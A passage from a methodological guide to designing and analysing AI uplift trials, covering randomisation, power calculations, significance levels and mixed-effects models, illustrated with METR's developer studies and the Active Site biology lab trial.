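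The main interval treats the 246 tasks as independent, without clustering by developer. This is less of a mistake than it would be if each developer worked in only one condition. A fast developer is fast in both conditions, so most of what a person's tasks have in common drops out of the comparison. V_CP, the variation between developers in how much AI helps or hinders them, remains. Becker and colleagues argue that clustering isn't clearly necessary when each task is randomized separately and the developers aren't a random sample, but accept that it is appropriate if the developers are treated as one. Clustered standard errors gave similar results. A bootstrap that resampled developers, and then tasks within developers, gave somewhat wider intervals.

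This is again the choice between treating participants as fixed or random. The main interval suits a claim about these 16 people, but a claim about experienced open-source developers in general should use the wider one. The main interval starts at 2%, so it would not have to widen much to include zero.

In three of the trial's 54 screen recordings of work without AI, the developer used it anyway, which was too rare to change the result much. In about 16% of the recordings with AI allowed, developers didn't use it. This wasn't a breach, because the trial measured the effect of access. Leaving out each developer's first eight tasks with AI made little difference, so inexperience with the tools probably doesn't explain the slowdown. However, developers chose the order of their tasks after seeing which ones allowed AI, so they could have saved one kind for when they were tired. METR had no reports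 of this but couldn't rule it out.

METR first assigned tasks in blocks to balance the conditions, but the developers' task lists were too short for this, so the team switched to coin flips after 25 tasks. Researchers who write their own tasks don't have this problem and should balance the conditions.

### Why the repeat was harder

METR's second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools, had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* why they consider its results unreliable. With AI, tasks took an estimated 18% less time for the returning developers (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (interval from 15% less to 9% more).

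The main problem, even with the larger sample, was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and METR's decision to cut pay to $50 an hour probably made recruitment harder. Of the developers who did take part, 30% to 50% told METR that they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 without it. These are the tasks on which AI helps most, so the estimate of AI's benefit is probably too low.

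This also happened to some extent in the first trial. A participant wrote in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts* that he hadn't wanted to risk having important or daunting tasks randomly assigned to the condition without AI.

Other problems arose after assignment. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. Developers who did something else while an AI agent ran found it hard to say how long a task had taken.

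Random assignment makes groups comparable only among the people and tasks that enter the study and stay in it. In biology uplift trials, researchers choose the tasks, so participants can't hold any back, but they can refuse to join, give up early or leave. If more people give up in the internet condition, analyzing only finished work compares people with AI to a more persistent group without it. Counting unfinished tasks as failures avoids this problem when the outcome is success, but there is no equally simple solution when the outcome is time.

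METR has considered assigning each developer to a single condition for all their tasks. Developers could then no longer choose tasks knowing that each one might be randomly assigned to either condition, but more of them might refuse to take part, and the trial would have less statistical power. In a survey report, METR (2026) adds that trials may keep getting more expensive as the extra effort needed to do the same work without AI grows.

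The latest attempt has no unaided condition. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published in November, participants had eight hours to make a script for fine-tuning an AI model run faster. METR randomly gave them either Anthropic's Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as those with Opus 4.6 got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. In this design, participants keep access to AI and can't choose their task. But the study used only one script, and it can't show how much either model improves on the internet alone because it compares the models only with each other.

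Trials of biological risk still need the internet baseline, but novices with no laboratory experience have less reason than programmers to resent working without AI.

### Rooms, sessions and other hidden groups

Shared rooms, sessions, teams and supervisors do the most harm when they coincide with the conditions.

Suppose all 25 people with AI work in one laboratory room and all 25 without it work in another. One room might have a better incubator or a more helpful supervisor. If rooms differ with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the true standard error of the uplift rises from 0.49 to 0.86. The analyst will still calculate 0.49, because the variation in scores within each room doesn't include differences between rooms. If AI provided no real uplift, such a study would still find a significant effect about a quarter of the time.

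With one room per arm, the difference between the arms is the uplift plus the difference between the rooms, and no statistical method can separate the two. Adding a "room" term to the model doesn't help, since it would be identical to the term for AI. To estimate how much rooms differ, a study needs at least two rooms in the same condition, and even two per arm would give a very rough estimate. With five per arm, the standard error in the example would be about 0.58, and the analyst could estimate it from the data.

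Alternatively, each room can host both conditions. A good incubator then helps both groups, so its effect cancels out of the comparison, just as general skill does when each person works in both conditions. But people in the same room can share what they learned from the AI. Running the conditions in the same rooms at different times, in random order, keeps the groups apart while still giving them the same equipment.

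If researchers assign whole teams to conditions, the number of teams limits the precision, however many members each has. According to Judd and colleagues, when people and tasks come to a study in ready-made groups, or blocks, such as a class with its own exercises, the analysis should usually treat the blocks as another random factor, and the study then needs enough blocks.

People tested at the same time also form a hidden group. If most of the internet arm works in March and most of the AI arm in May, the estimated uplift includes the effect of anything that changed in April. If the AI model changes during a study in which both arms run side by side, the new version doesn't bias the comparison, but the estimate becomes an average over two versions, weighted by how much work people did with each. The AI condition may also include several models from the start. In the recordings from METR's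 first trial, developers used at least six. The internet condition changes too, because search engines now often show AI-written answers. Becker and colleagues allowed search engines in the condition without AI, which was practical but meant that the condition wasn't entirely free of AI.

### A checklist for randomisation

- Decide what the study assigns to conditions: people, teams, rooms or single tasks. Plan the analysis around that unit.
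- Settle the list of tasks, and collect any forecasts or pretest scores, before anyone knows the assignments.
- Have a computer make the assignments, and hide each one from recruiters and participants until the person has joined.
- If people work in both conditions, give each person equal numbers of tasks in each, use every task equally often in each, and balance the order.
- Put several rooms, sessions and supervisors in every condition, or run both conditions in each of them.
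- Run the conditions over the same weeks, and fix the model version if the developer allows it. Otherwise record the version behind every score.
- Record who used AI in each condition, who talked to whom, and which tasks people dropped or left unfinished.
- Keep everyone in the condition they were assigned to when analysing the results, including those who broke the rules.

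## Choosing how many people and tasks to include

After choosing a design, a team still has to choose how many people will take part and how many tasks they will attempt, since the variance depends on both. It is better to decide first how much uplift would change a decision. Many teams instead start from the number of people they can afford and then look for an effect size that brings the power to 80%. Once a team has decided what uplift matters, it can run a pilot to learn how people perform, calculate the power, try other mixes of people and tasks, and register the plan before the main study begins. The largest laboratory trial so far did most of this, but its success rates were far lower than planned, and it ended with nine successes in total.

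### The smallest uplift that would change a decision

A study may include too few people or tasks if the team calculates power for the effect it expects, or for one that an earlier study reported. Published effects are often too large, because small studies tend to reach significance only when luck exaggerates the effect. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* cites evidence that replications in the social and behavioural sciences typically find effects less than half as large as the originals.

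The effect size to plan for is the smallest uplift that would make a developer or government act differently, for example by adding a safeguard. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 biosecurity experts, virologists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). Their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 was 0.3%. It rose to 0.7% when respondents imagined a trial in which AI raised novices' success at the core steps of making a virus from 5% to 25%. A developer that would add safeguards if the risk doubled could therefore plan to detect a rise in success of roughly 20 percentage points. The forecasts may be wrong, but they connect a trial result to a decision. METR gives a rise of 15 percentage points as an example of a larger uplift whose implications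 people could now judge.

If nobody can name a threshold, *Principles and Guidelines* suggests planning for an effect of 0.3 to 0.4 standard deviations. At its recommended significance level of 0.005, 80% power requires about 300 people per arm for an effect of 0.3 and 170 for an effect of 0.4. The median study that Paskov and colleagues discussed had 55 people per arm, which at the same significance level is enough to reliably detect only effects of about 0.7 standard deviations or more.

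### What a pilot can and cannot tell

A pilot should estimate the variance components if the outcome is a score on a scale, or the base rate (the success rate without AI) if the outcome is pass-or-fail. Small pilots give poor estimates of both. If 4 of 20 people succeed, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from about 6% to 44%. If the true rate is 6.6%, about a quarter of 20-person pilots will have no successes. A pilot with three or four tasks also gives almost no information about V_CT, the variation in uplift between tasks.

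A team should therefore calculate power for the pessimistic end of the range as well as for the best guess. The pilot should also include beginners, because testing a protocol on laboratory staff can show that it works, but not how often beginners will succeed with it.

### Calculating and simulating power

For an average score, the minimum detectable effect is a multiple of the standard error. With a two-sided level of 5% and 80% power,

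minimum detectable effect ≈ (1.96 + 0.84) × standard error = 2.8 × standard error

In the earlier example, with 25 people per arm and six random tasks, the standard error of 0.49 points gives about 1.4 points. The multiplier should be somewhat larger with so few tasks.

Formulas become awkward when people attempt several pass-or-fail tasks and some drop out. Simulation handles this more easily. The team writes a short program that:

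1. draws an ability for each imaginary participant, and a difficulty and an uplift for each task, using the pilot's variance components;
2. assigns conditions as the real study will, and generates successes and failures;
3. runs the planned analysis and records whether the effect is significant;
4. repeats all this a thousand times or more.

The share of simulation runs with a significant effect estimates the power. With 1,000 runs, an estimate of 80% is accurate to within about 2.5 percentage points. If the tasks are random, the program must draw new ones in every run. A second set of runs with the average uplift set to zero shows whether the analysis gives false positives only 5% of the time.

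The effect size in the simulation has to come from outside the study. *Effects of flanker size and flanker eccentricity on the spatial integration*, a reading experiment, estimated its power at 100% by repeatedly drawing 117 people and 117 items from its own finished data and simulating new results. Such a simulation starts from the effect the study observed, so it cannot show whether the sample was large enough to detect a smaller effect. The paper also relied on a rule of thumb of 1,600 observations per condition. This rule is a poor guide for uplift trials because 1,600 answers could come from 800 people or from eight.

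### One more task or one more person

Suppose a team can run at most 300 attempts in a trial with separate arms, with the same variance components as the earlier example. The last column shows how many extra people per arm would improve precision as much as giving everyone one more task, if the tasks are random.

| People per arm | Tasks per person | Standard error, random tasks | Standard error, fixed tasks | One more task is worth |
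|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 2 | 0.57 | 0.27 | more than any number of people |
| 50 | 3 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 58 people per arm |
| 30 | 5 | 0.48 | 0.37 | 6 people per arm |
| 25 | 6 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 3 people per arm |
| 15 | 10 | 0.53 | 0.48 | half a person per arm |

With random tasks and a fixed number of attempts, using fewer people and more tasks lowers the standard error as long as V_CT/K is larger than (V_P + V_CP)/J. Here the two are equal at five tasks and 30 people per arm. When the same people work both with and without AI, differences in general skill cancel out, so the number of people matters less and the number of tasks matters more. The best use of 300 attempts is then about 19 people with 16 tasks each, which gives a standard error of 0.31. Even with this design, if only ten people take part, as in the non-science group that Zhang and colleagues recruited, the standard error in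 this example cannot fall below 0.24, however many tasks they do.

With fixed tasks, more people are always better if only attempts cost money. But recruiting and training people costs money too. In a trial with separate arms, if each new person costs as much as r attempts, the best number of tasks is about

K = √[r × V_E / (V_P + V_CP)]

For r = 20, this gives about six tasks in the example.

Studies in psychology and neuroscience disagree about the general advice, which is expected if the components differ between kinds of experiment. Miller (2023), in *How Many Participants?*, simulated experiments by sampling from eight large reaction-time datasets, holding the total number of trials constant. For most of the 19 effects, testing many people with few trials each gave more power than testing fewer people with more trials each. *Balance of power* reports simulations with the opposite result.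 For a moderate effect, 30 people with one session each gave 23% power, while 15 people with two sessions each gave 34%. *Power Contours* describes an intermediate case, in which everyone's effect has the same direction and testing fewer people with more trials each hardly changes power.

Adding tasks brings diminishing returns. In *Published estimates of group differences in multisensory integration are inflated*, a simulated comparison of two populations needed 450 people with one stimulus, 300 with two, and 205 with sixteen.

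### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research non-profit, ran the trial that Hong and colleagues report. From June to August 2025, 153 novices worked on five laboratory tasks in up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. An independent statistician randomised the participants after they had all taken a four-hour course on using language models.

Participants received goals but no protocols. Without help from staff, they had to work out which methods to use and pick materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The 77 people in the AI arm could use the internet and any current model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. The 76 in the internet arm used computers that blocked AI tools, including AI summaries in search results. Both arms could read discussion forums but not post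 on them.

The staff who assessed the samples did not know which arm each sample came from. The two arms worked in separate spaces, which made it harder for participants to share advice across arms, but any difference between the spaces could also affect the measured uplift.

The primary outcome was success at all three core tasks, which were cell culture, molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) and virus production. The p-values are one-sided.

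| Outcome | Internet | AI | Risk ratio (95% interval) | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 0.76 |
| Micropipetting | 78% | 82% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | 0.33 |
| Cell culture | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 0.06 |
| Molecular cloning | 18% | 16% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 0.75 |
| Virus production | 12% | 18% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 0.19 |
| RNA measurement | 7% | 10% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 0.29 |

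The primary result rests on only nine successes, and two more in the AI arm would have moved the risk ratio from 0.79 to 1.18. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, cell culture success was 80% with AI and 63% without (p = 0.025). But people decided whether to keep attending after they knew their arm, so random assignment does less to make these two groups comparable.

### Where 75 people per arm came from

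Hong and colleagues based their sample size on pilot simulations of the three core tasks. The table shows the success rates they assumed and the rates they later observed.

| Core task | Assumed, internet | Assumed, AI | Observed, internet | Observed, AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cell culture | 53% | 58% | 55% | 69% |
| Molecular cloning | 58.5% | 85.5% | 18% | 16% |
| Virus production | 42% | 63% | 12% | 18% |

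If success at one task had no bearing on the others, the chance of completing all three would be the product of the three rates. That gives 0.53 × 0.585 × 0.42, or about 13%, with the internet, and about 31% with AI. Hong and colleagues expected people who did well at cell culture to do well at virus production too, and assumed a correlation of 0.40. The chance of succeeding at both tasks is then

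p_cell × p_virus + 0.40 × √[p_cell(1 − p_cell) × p_virus(1 − p_virus)]

For the internet arm, this is 0.223 + 0.099 = 0.321. Multiplying by the cloning rate of 0.585 gives 18.8%, as in the paper. The same steps give about 39% for the AI arm, although Hong and colleagues report 40.4%.

Correlation raises the completion rate because the successes gather in the same people.

The usual formula for comparing two proportions, p₁ without AI and p₂ with it, is

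people per arm = [a√(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + b√(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₂ − p₁)²

where p̄ is the average of the two proportions, a is 1.645 for a one-sided level of 5%, and b is 1.28 for 90% power. With 18.8% and 40.4% it gives 75 people per arm. With 39% in place of 40.4% it gives about 81, and with independent tasks about 87. The choice of correlation therefore made little difference to the sample size.

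### Why the trial had too little power

The assumed success rates for cloning and virus production made much more difference, because novices in the internet arm succeeded at these tasks only about a third as often as planned. Cell culture came out close to the assumption for that arm. (Hong and colleagues write that its baseline was much higher than anticipated, which is hard to square with the 53% in their calculation.)

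The correlation between tasks was stronger than the researchers had assumed. If the three tasks had been independent, the observed success rates would have led about 1% of the internet arm to complete all three, but 6.6% did. This was partly because participants could attempt virus production only after succeeding at cell culture. But skill at cloning also went with skill at virus production, since five of the nine people in the internet arm who produced virus completed all three tasks. Without these correlations, the trial might have had hardly any participants who completed all three tasks, and so few successes to compare.

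Hong and colleagues took the internet arm's result, 6.6%, as the base rate and estimated the power at about 36% for an odds ratio of 2 (a rise to about 12%) and 73% for an odds ratio of 3 (a rise to about 17%). A trial would need about 250 people per arm to detect a doubling to 13.2% with 80% power at a one-sided significance level of 5%.

The same trial had more power to detect a larger effect. With about 76 people per arm and the same base rate, the formula gives roughly 85% power for a rise of 15 percentage points, though the real figure is somewhat lower because the trial used a slightly stricter exact test. A decision-maker who would act only on a rise that large needed a trial only slightly larger than this one, while one who would act on a doubling of the base rate needed more than three times as many people.

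Forecasts could have given an earlier warning. The median respondent in the survey by Parry and colleagues predicted success rates of 12% with the internet and 27% with AI, which would have required about 120 people per arm for 90% power. The superforecasters predicted 8% and 16%, which would have required about 280. The virologists predicted 30% and 40%, which was furthest from the actual results. Active Site commissioned the survey in August 2025, too late to inform the sample size. A team planning a new trial could survey such a panel first, which would take little effort compared with eight weeks of laboratory work.

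### Ways to get more information, and what they cost

Two arms of 250 people would require 78,000 hours of laboratory work, at 156 hours per person. The cost may not rise in proportion, since METR reports that most of the trial's costs were fixed. METR also says that giving participants another AI model is straightforward once they are in place. That is true if everyone in the AI arm may use it, but comparing two models with each other would require another arm.

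Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilots or longer trials. A pilot of 60 people would estimate a 6.6% success rate to within about six points either way, enough to show that 18.8% was too optimistic, but 60 people is more than a third of the size of the trial. The team could save some of the expense by piloting only the internet condition, since most of the harm to the trial's planning comes from getting the base rate wrong.

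**Partial progress.** Recording how many stages each participant completes provides information even about those who don't finish the task. Suppose participants are spread evenly over six stages and AI doubles everyone's odds of getting beyond any stage. A trial would need about 80 people per arm for 80% power, compared with about 300 if it counted only whether people finished and the base rate was 6.6%.

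Hong and colleagues pre-registered one milestone per task and later divided four tasks into smaller steps. The AI arm did better on three of the four milestones, including cell culture, where 75% reached it with AI and 65% without. It also did better on 21 of the 22 steps. The steps are strongly correlated, because everyone who completed step five of a task had also completed the four before it, and the same people appear in all four tasks. Treating the steps as independent would therefore overstate the evidence, since 22 fair coins would land at least 21 heads less than once in 100,000 tries. A model that uses each person's furthest step put the probability that AI helped at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task.

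Partial progress can also be a weaker proxy for danger than completion. One of the steps only required participants to report that they had started the task. In cloning, the AI arm was ahead at every step until the last, where it fell behind, so an outcome based on early steps would have wrongly suggested that the AI arm completed more plasmids.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, the ten-person pilot at Los Alamos, suggests dividing the protocol into segments that people can attempt even after failing the previous one. Researchers can then still measure how someone performs on later segments after an early failure. This makes the study less realistic, since an attacker who ruins one step doesn't receive a fresh sample for the next.

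Time to success can distinguish between two people who both succeed, even if a pass-or-fail outcome treats them as identical when one took five weeks longer. Cell culture took an average of 33 days with AI and 39 without, counting people who never succeeded as taking the full 53 days. The six-day difference had a 95% interval of about 1 to 11 days, so it was statistically significant, although the difference in success rates was not. For cloning and the complete core sequence, so few people finished that measuring time added almost no information. The comparison is also weaker because people worked on several tasks at once, so the time to finish one depended partly on which they chose to do first.

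A sequential trial recruits in cohorts and can stop early or expand after an interim analysis. Testing at the 5% level each time raises the false-positive rate to about 8% with two analyses and about 14% with five. A common solution is to set a much stricter threshold early, for example a p-value below about 0.005 halfway through, so that the final test can use a threshold of about 0.048.

A more modest version looks only at the overall success rate, without revealing who was in which arm. Under the Active Site trial's assumptions, about 15 of the first 50 people would have completed the core tasks. At the actual rate, about three would have. After seeing so few successes, the team could have enlarged later cohorts with almost no effect on the false-positive rate.

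The Active Site trial randomised everyone in a single batch, so it could not use this option. Running the trial in cohorts would take longer, and AI models would change between cohorts. METR suggests making use of these changes with a "continuous" trial that keeps recruiting people as new models come out. Each cohort would need its own internet arm, because otherwise a change in recruitment could be mistaken for a change in uplift.

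### How strict the significance level should be

The Active Site trial used a one-sided test at 5%, which asks only whether AI helps. The 0.005 level in *Principles and Guidelines* is far stricter, with exceptions for direct replications and very large trials. For a doubling from 6.6%, the choice has these consequences:

| Significance level | People per arm for 80% power | Power with about 76 per arm |
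|---|---|---|
| 0.005, two-sided | 550 | 7% |
| 0.05, two-sided | 320 | 27% |
| 0.05, one-sided | 250 | 39% |
| 0.10, one-sided | 180 | 53% |
| 0.20, one-sided | 120 | 70% |

*Principles and Guidelines* defends the strict level by arguing that early results set precedents and researchers have many ways to analyse their data. That is a good argument about what should count as established knowledge, but errors in a safety decision have different consequences. People may die if a trial misses a real danger, whereas a false alarm leads a developer to add an unnecessary safeguard, which costs money and blocks some legitimate scientists.

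Suppose there is a 30% chance that AI doubles novices' success and a 70% chance that it makes no difference, and that a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm. With about 76 people per arm and a one-sided significance level of 5%, the trial would miss a doubling 61% of the time, so the expected loss is 0.70 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.61 × 5, or about 0.95 false alarms. At a level of 20%, it falls to about 0.59. If the two errors are equally bad, the expected losses are about 0.22 and 0.23, so loosening the level doesn't help. At a level of 0.5%, the trial would miss a doubling 93% of the time, so a safety team that relied on it would very probably do nothing whether or not AI doubled success.

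A looser significance level makes sense for deciding on precautions when a miss would do much more harm than a false alarm, as long as the report doesn't present the result as proof that AI helps. How much more harm a miss would do depends on whether the developer can correct it. METR points out that the developer of a closed model can tighten its safeguards after a later trial finds a problem. A developer that has released a model's weights can't recall them, so it should accept more false alarms.

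A one-sided test suits this purpose because a developer would respond in the same way whether AI makes no difference or makes people perform worse. With this test, the team cannot claim that AI hindered people, however large the gap. A one-sided 5% test has the same cut-off as a two-sided 10% test in the direction of interest.

The Los Alamos team rejects significance testing for uplift studies and prefers detailed observation of how people use AI. This is understandable with five people per arm, since only a gap of at least four successes could have been significant. On the first attempt, three people with AI and one without completed the protocol. Observation revealed things that a success rate would not show, such as an earlier version of the AI telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none.

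Their rule for sample size is less convincing. They suggest making the AI arm about as large as the inverse of the chance that an attacker gives up after a failure. If that chance is 1%, the arm would need 100 people, which is meant to catch successes that happen about 1% of the time. But 100 people have only a 63% chance of producing at least one such success, and it takes about 300 to reach 95%. A single success also would not show that AI caused it.

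### What to register

Any of these choices becomes misleading if the team makes it after seeing the results. For example, a team could call the cell culture result (p = 0.059) significant if it had chosen a one-sided level of 10% in advance, but not if it chose that level afterwards. The trial also tested four individual tasks as secondary outcomes without correcting for the number of tests. If AI had no effect and the tests were independent, at least one would come out significant about 19% of the time. Hong and colleagues argue that each task measures a distinct skill, which is a reason to report the tasks separately, but not to treat the best result as if its task had been the only one tested.

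The registration should state:

- the smallest uplift of interest and who would act on it;
- the base rates or variance components behind the sample size, and where they came from;
- the numbers of people and tasks, and whether the tasks are fixed or random;
- one primary outcome, the test and its level, and whether it is one-sided;
- how the analysis will count people who leave;
- any interim looks and the rule for stopping or expanding.

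*STREAM (ChemBio)* asks teams to state clearly in their reports what an uplift experiment does and doesn't have the power to show. A team that has registered these points has already written most of that statement.

A registered analysis plan can still change for good reasons. Active Site had registered a z-test, which relies on an approximation that works badly when there are very few successes. Before learning who was in which arm, the team switched to Fisher's exact test and registered the new plan.

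## Analysing success and scores with mixed-effects models

Two recent biology trials have opposite weaknesses. Hong and colleagues had 153 people but only five tasks, while Zhang and colleagues had only ten people for their 206 written questions. A mixed-effects model can handle both kinds of data because it estimates the variation between people and between tasks together. But it can't make up for having few people or few tasks, and in either case the standard software often gives intervals that are too narrow.

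### The model for scores

For participant i on task j, the model is

score = b₀ + b₁ × AI + pᵢ + qᵢ × AI + tⱼ + uⱼ × AI + e

where AI is +½ if the person had AI and −½ if not. The two fixed effects are b₀, the overall average, and b₁, the average uplift. The intercepts pᵢ and tⱼ raise or lower all the scores of one person or on one task. The slopes qᵢ and uⱼ let the uplift differ between people and between tasks. In the R package lme4, this is

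score ~ ai + (1 + ai | participant) + (1 + ai | task)

This is the earlier variance-component model in another form. The variance of uⱼ is 2 × V_CT, or 0.5 with the invented values used so far, and the variance of qᵢ is 2 × V_CP, or 0.6. In a trial with separate arms, nobody works in both conditions, so the analyst can't estimate how uplift differs from person to person. The analyst therefore leaves out qᵢ, and the participant intercept absorbs that variation.

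The table shows what happens when an analyst leaves out one term and keeps the rest. The figures for pᵢ and uⱼ assume 25 people per arm and six tasks. The figures for qᵢ assume ten people who each do 100 tasks, half of them with AI.

| Term | What it absorbs | If omitted |
|---|---|---|
| pᵢ | Some people do better on everything | Standard error of 0.34 instead of 0.49, and false positives about 17% of the time |
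| qᵢ | AI helps some people more than others | Standard error of 0.12 instead of 0.27, and false positives more than a third of the time |
| tⱼ | Some tasks are harder for everyone | Difficulty adds noise, and shifts the estimated uplift if one condition got harder tasks |
| uⱼ | AI helps more on some tasks than others | Standard error of 0.39 instead of 0.49, and false positives about 11% of the time for claims about tasks in general |

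Which term matters most depends on the design. When the same people work in both conditions, general skill cancels out of the uplift, so leaving out pᵢ does less damage. Leaving out qᵢ in this design can do severe damage if there are few people and many tasks, because the software treats a thousand answers from ten people as a thousand independent pieces of evidence about the uplift.

### The model for right-or-wrong answers

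For success and failure, analysts usually put the same terms into a logistic model:

log(odds of success) = b₀ + b₁ × AI + pᵢ + qᵢ × AI + tⱼ + uⱼ × AI

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 20% chance means odds of 0.25. The model has no remainder term because it already treats each answer as a weighted coin flip. The exponential of b₁ is an odds ratio, the factor by which AI multiplies the odds.

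That odds ratio describes a given person on a given task, and it is usually larger than the odds ratio between the two conditions' average success rates. Suppose AI raises the chance of success on a question of typical difficulty from 5% to 17%, and difficulty varies between questions with a standard deviation of 2 on the log-odds scale. The average success rate across all questions rises from about 13% to about 27%. Both averages are higher than the typical values because success rates on easy questions can be far above these, while those on hard questions can't fall below zero. The success rate more than triples on the typical question (an odds ratio of 3.9) and about doubles on average (an odds ratio of 2.4).

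Both pairs of figures are correct, but a reader who wants to know how many more attempts would succeed needs the averages. An analyst can get them by predicting the chance of success for every person and task in each condition, then averaging those predictions.

### Which slopes to keep

Researchers rarely argue about random intercepts, but they do disagree about random slopes. *Apparent Talker Variability and Speaking Style Similarity Can Enhance Comprehension*, a study of how people understand accented speech, includes all random intercepts by default and describes this as uncontroversial.

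In 2013, Barr, Levy, Scheepers and Tily recommended "maximal" models, which include every random effect that the design allows. The main argument for these models is that if the effect of a condition really does vary between people or items, leaving out the random slope for that condition produces false positives. In *Parsimonious Mixed Models* (2015), Bates, Kliegl and colleagues replied that maximal models often fail to converge, meaning that the software can't settle on a best set of values. They argued that this usually happens because the model is too complex for the data, not because of the algorithm. Even a model that converges can be impossible to interpret, so they recommended simplifying the model until the data can support it.

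*Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models* (2015) takes a similar position and adds that overcomplicated models often produce nonsensical correlations of exactly −1 or +1. Unneeded slopes can also reduce power. *How Well Can Saliency Models Predict Fixation Selection in Scenes* explains that if a slope hardly varies in reality, a maximal model may miss true effects because of unnecessary protection against false positives.

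In a balanced linear design, the choice of random effects doesn't change the estimated uplift, as the simulations in *Balancing Type I Error and Power in Linear Mixed Models* show. It changes only the standard error, so the two sides mostly disagree about how wide the confidence interval should be.

Barr's argument for including random slopes is the stronger one for uplift trials. Models of psychology experiments often include several conditions and their interactions, so the number of parameters grows quickly. An uplift trial usually has one comparison, AI against no AI, and so at most two slopes. Letting the data decide whether to keep a slope is also risky when there are few tasks. In the example with 25 people per arm and six tasks, a standard test would fail to detect the variation in uplift between tasks about a third of the time. An analyst who dropped the slope in those cases would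 be treating the tasks as fixed without saying so.

Bates's side has the better case on correlations. The lme4 formula above also estimates the correlation between a task's intercept and its slope, which describes whether AI helps more on harder tasks, and six tasks are too few to estimate it. Setting this correlation to zero is reasonable if the conditions are coded as ±½. If they were coded as 0 and 1, the intercept would be performance without AI, and the coding alone would produce a correlation of about −0.3 in the example.

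The analyst should decide the order in which to simplify the model before seeing the results. *ManyBabies 3*, a study of infant learning across many laboratories, planned to drop slopes for interactions first, then slopes for laboratories, then slopes for participants, and finally intercepts. An uplift team could drop the correlations first and keep the task slope if it wants to make claims about tasks in general.

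A convergence warning doesn't always mean that the model needs simplifying. Researchers should first try a second fitting algorithm, which takes a minute and doesn't change the model's specification. *Mixed Effects Models are Sometimes Terrible* (2017) lists common habits, including removing slopes at random until the warning disappears and ignoring the warning. It also disputes the assumption that failed convergence means the random effects are wrong, since the statistical literature hasn't clearly shown this.

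### When there are few people or few tasks

To estimate how much uplift varies between tasks, the software subtracts the spread expected by chance from the observed spread. With few tasks, the difference can be negative, and the software then sets the variance to zero, which lme4 reports as a singular fit. In the example, this would happen in about 8% of trials with six tasks and about a quarter of trials with three. The task slope is still in the model when this happens, but the standard error is nearly the same as if it had been left out.

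A zero here doesn't mean that AI helps equally on every task.

Even when the estimate isn't zero, it is rough, so the usual cut-off of 1.96 standard errors is too low. The Satterthwaite correction replaces it with a cut-off from a t-distribution, whose degrees of freedom are

2 × (estimated variance of the uplift)² / (variance of that estimate)

In the example, this gives about 17 degrees of freedom and a cut-off of 2.11. With 1,000 people per arm, the degrees of freedom fall to about 5 and the cut-off rises to about 2.5, even though the trial has more data. The extra people remove most of the uncertainty from other sources, so nearly all that remains comes from the six tasks.

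The Kenward-Roger correction also adjusts the degrees of freedom, and it enlarges the standard error to account for uncertainty in the estimated variances. The two corrections usually agree closely, but Kenward-Roger is the safer default in very small studies. The R packages that add them to lme4 support only linear models, while SAS and some other software support logistic models too. Neither correction helps much after a singular fit, because if the estimated variation between tasks is zero, the degrees of freedom depend almost entirely on the number of people.

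Another approach is to fit an ordinary regression with cluster-robust standard errors. The software adds up the prediction errors within each participant and uses the spread of those totals, which allows for any pattern of correlation within a person. But this method needs many participants. When each participant works in both conditions, the simplest version gives false positives about 10% of the time with ten participants and about 13% with six, instead of 5%. Small-sample versions, usually labelled CR2, largely fix this when combined with a Satterthwaite cut-off.

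Another common remedy is the wild cluster bootstrap, which randomly flips the signs of the residuals, one whole cluster at a time, to see how large an uplift chance could produce. Six clusters allow only 64 patterns of signs, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is about 0.03 and no result could reach the 0.005 level. Clustering by participant also doesn't account for the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks. It is possible to cluster by both participant and task, but the study then needs many participants and many tasks.

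Bayesian models deal with zero estimates more directly. The analyst gives each standard deviation a weakly informative prior, which makes absurd values unlikely without strongly favouring any particular value. The model then averages over the plausible values, so the interval for the uplift includes the uncertainty about how much tasks vary. One way to choose the prior is to work out what a given standard deviation would imply about the tasks. If the log odds ratio varies between tasks with a standard deviation of 0.5, 95% of tasks have an odds ratio within a factor of 2.7 of the typical one. With a standard deviation of 1, the factor is 7.

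With five or six tasks, the prior strongly influences the result, so the analyst should report the result under at least two priors. Bates and colleagues also warn that weakly informative priors don't fix a model that is too complex for its data. Such a model may run without errors even though its estimates of the extra parameters mostly reflect the priors.

### Ten people and 206 questions

The study by Zhang and colleagues, from the AI data company Scale AI and the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, gave its ten non-scientists six sets of written questions:

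| Question set | Questions | People per question | Time limit per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 60 | 2 | 1.5 hours |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 40 | 2 | 1.5 hours |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 40 | 2 | 1.5 hours |
| LAB-Bench | 28 | 2 | 1.5 hours |
| World Class Biology | 20 | 2 | 6 hours |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 18 | 1 | 4 hours |

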